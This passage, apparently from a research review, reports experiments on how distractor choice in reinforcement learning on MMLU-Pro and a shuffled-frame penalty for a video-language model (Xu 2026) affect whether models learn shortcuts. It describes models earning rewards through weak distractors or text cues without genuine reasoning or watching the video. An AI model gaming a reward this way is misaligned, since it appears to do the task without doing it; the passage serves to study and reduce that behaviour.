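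The choice of distractors affects reinforcement learning too. Guo and colleagues reduced questions from the text benchmark MMLU-Pro to two options, the correct answer and either the distractor that a model chose most often or the one it chose least often. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% after training with the tempting distractors and 39.9% with the weak ones, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2% and 49.4%. Weak distractors let a model earn rewards despite poor reasoning. Tempting distractors reduce that problem but can still contain a cue that a model learns later.

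As with VETO, the timing of the remedy seems to matter. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on video questions and measured the share of answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. This share rose from about 75% to 91% within a few training steps. Xu then penalised correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling. Starting the penalty before the rise brought the share down to 60%, while starting it later left it between 78% and 88%.

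This is only indirect evidence about cues in the text. Shuffling leaves every frame available, so a model that uses the video can still give the same answer when the order does not matter. The penalty also applies to correct answers to such questions, which may partly explain why accuracy fell from 82% without the penalty to 55% at its strongest setting.
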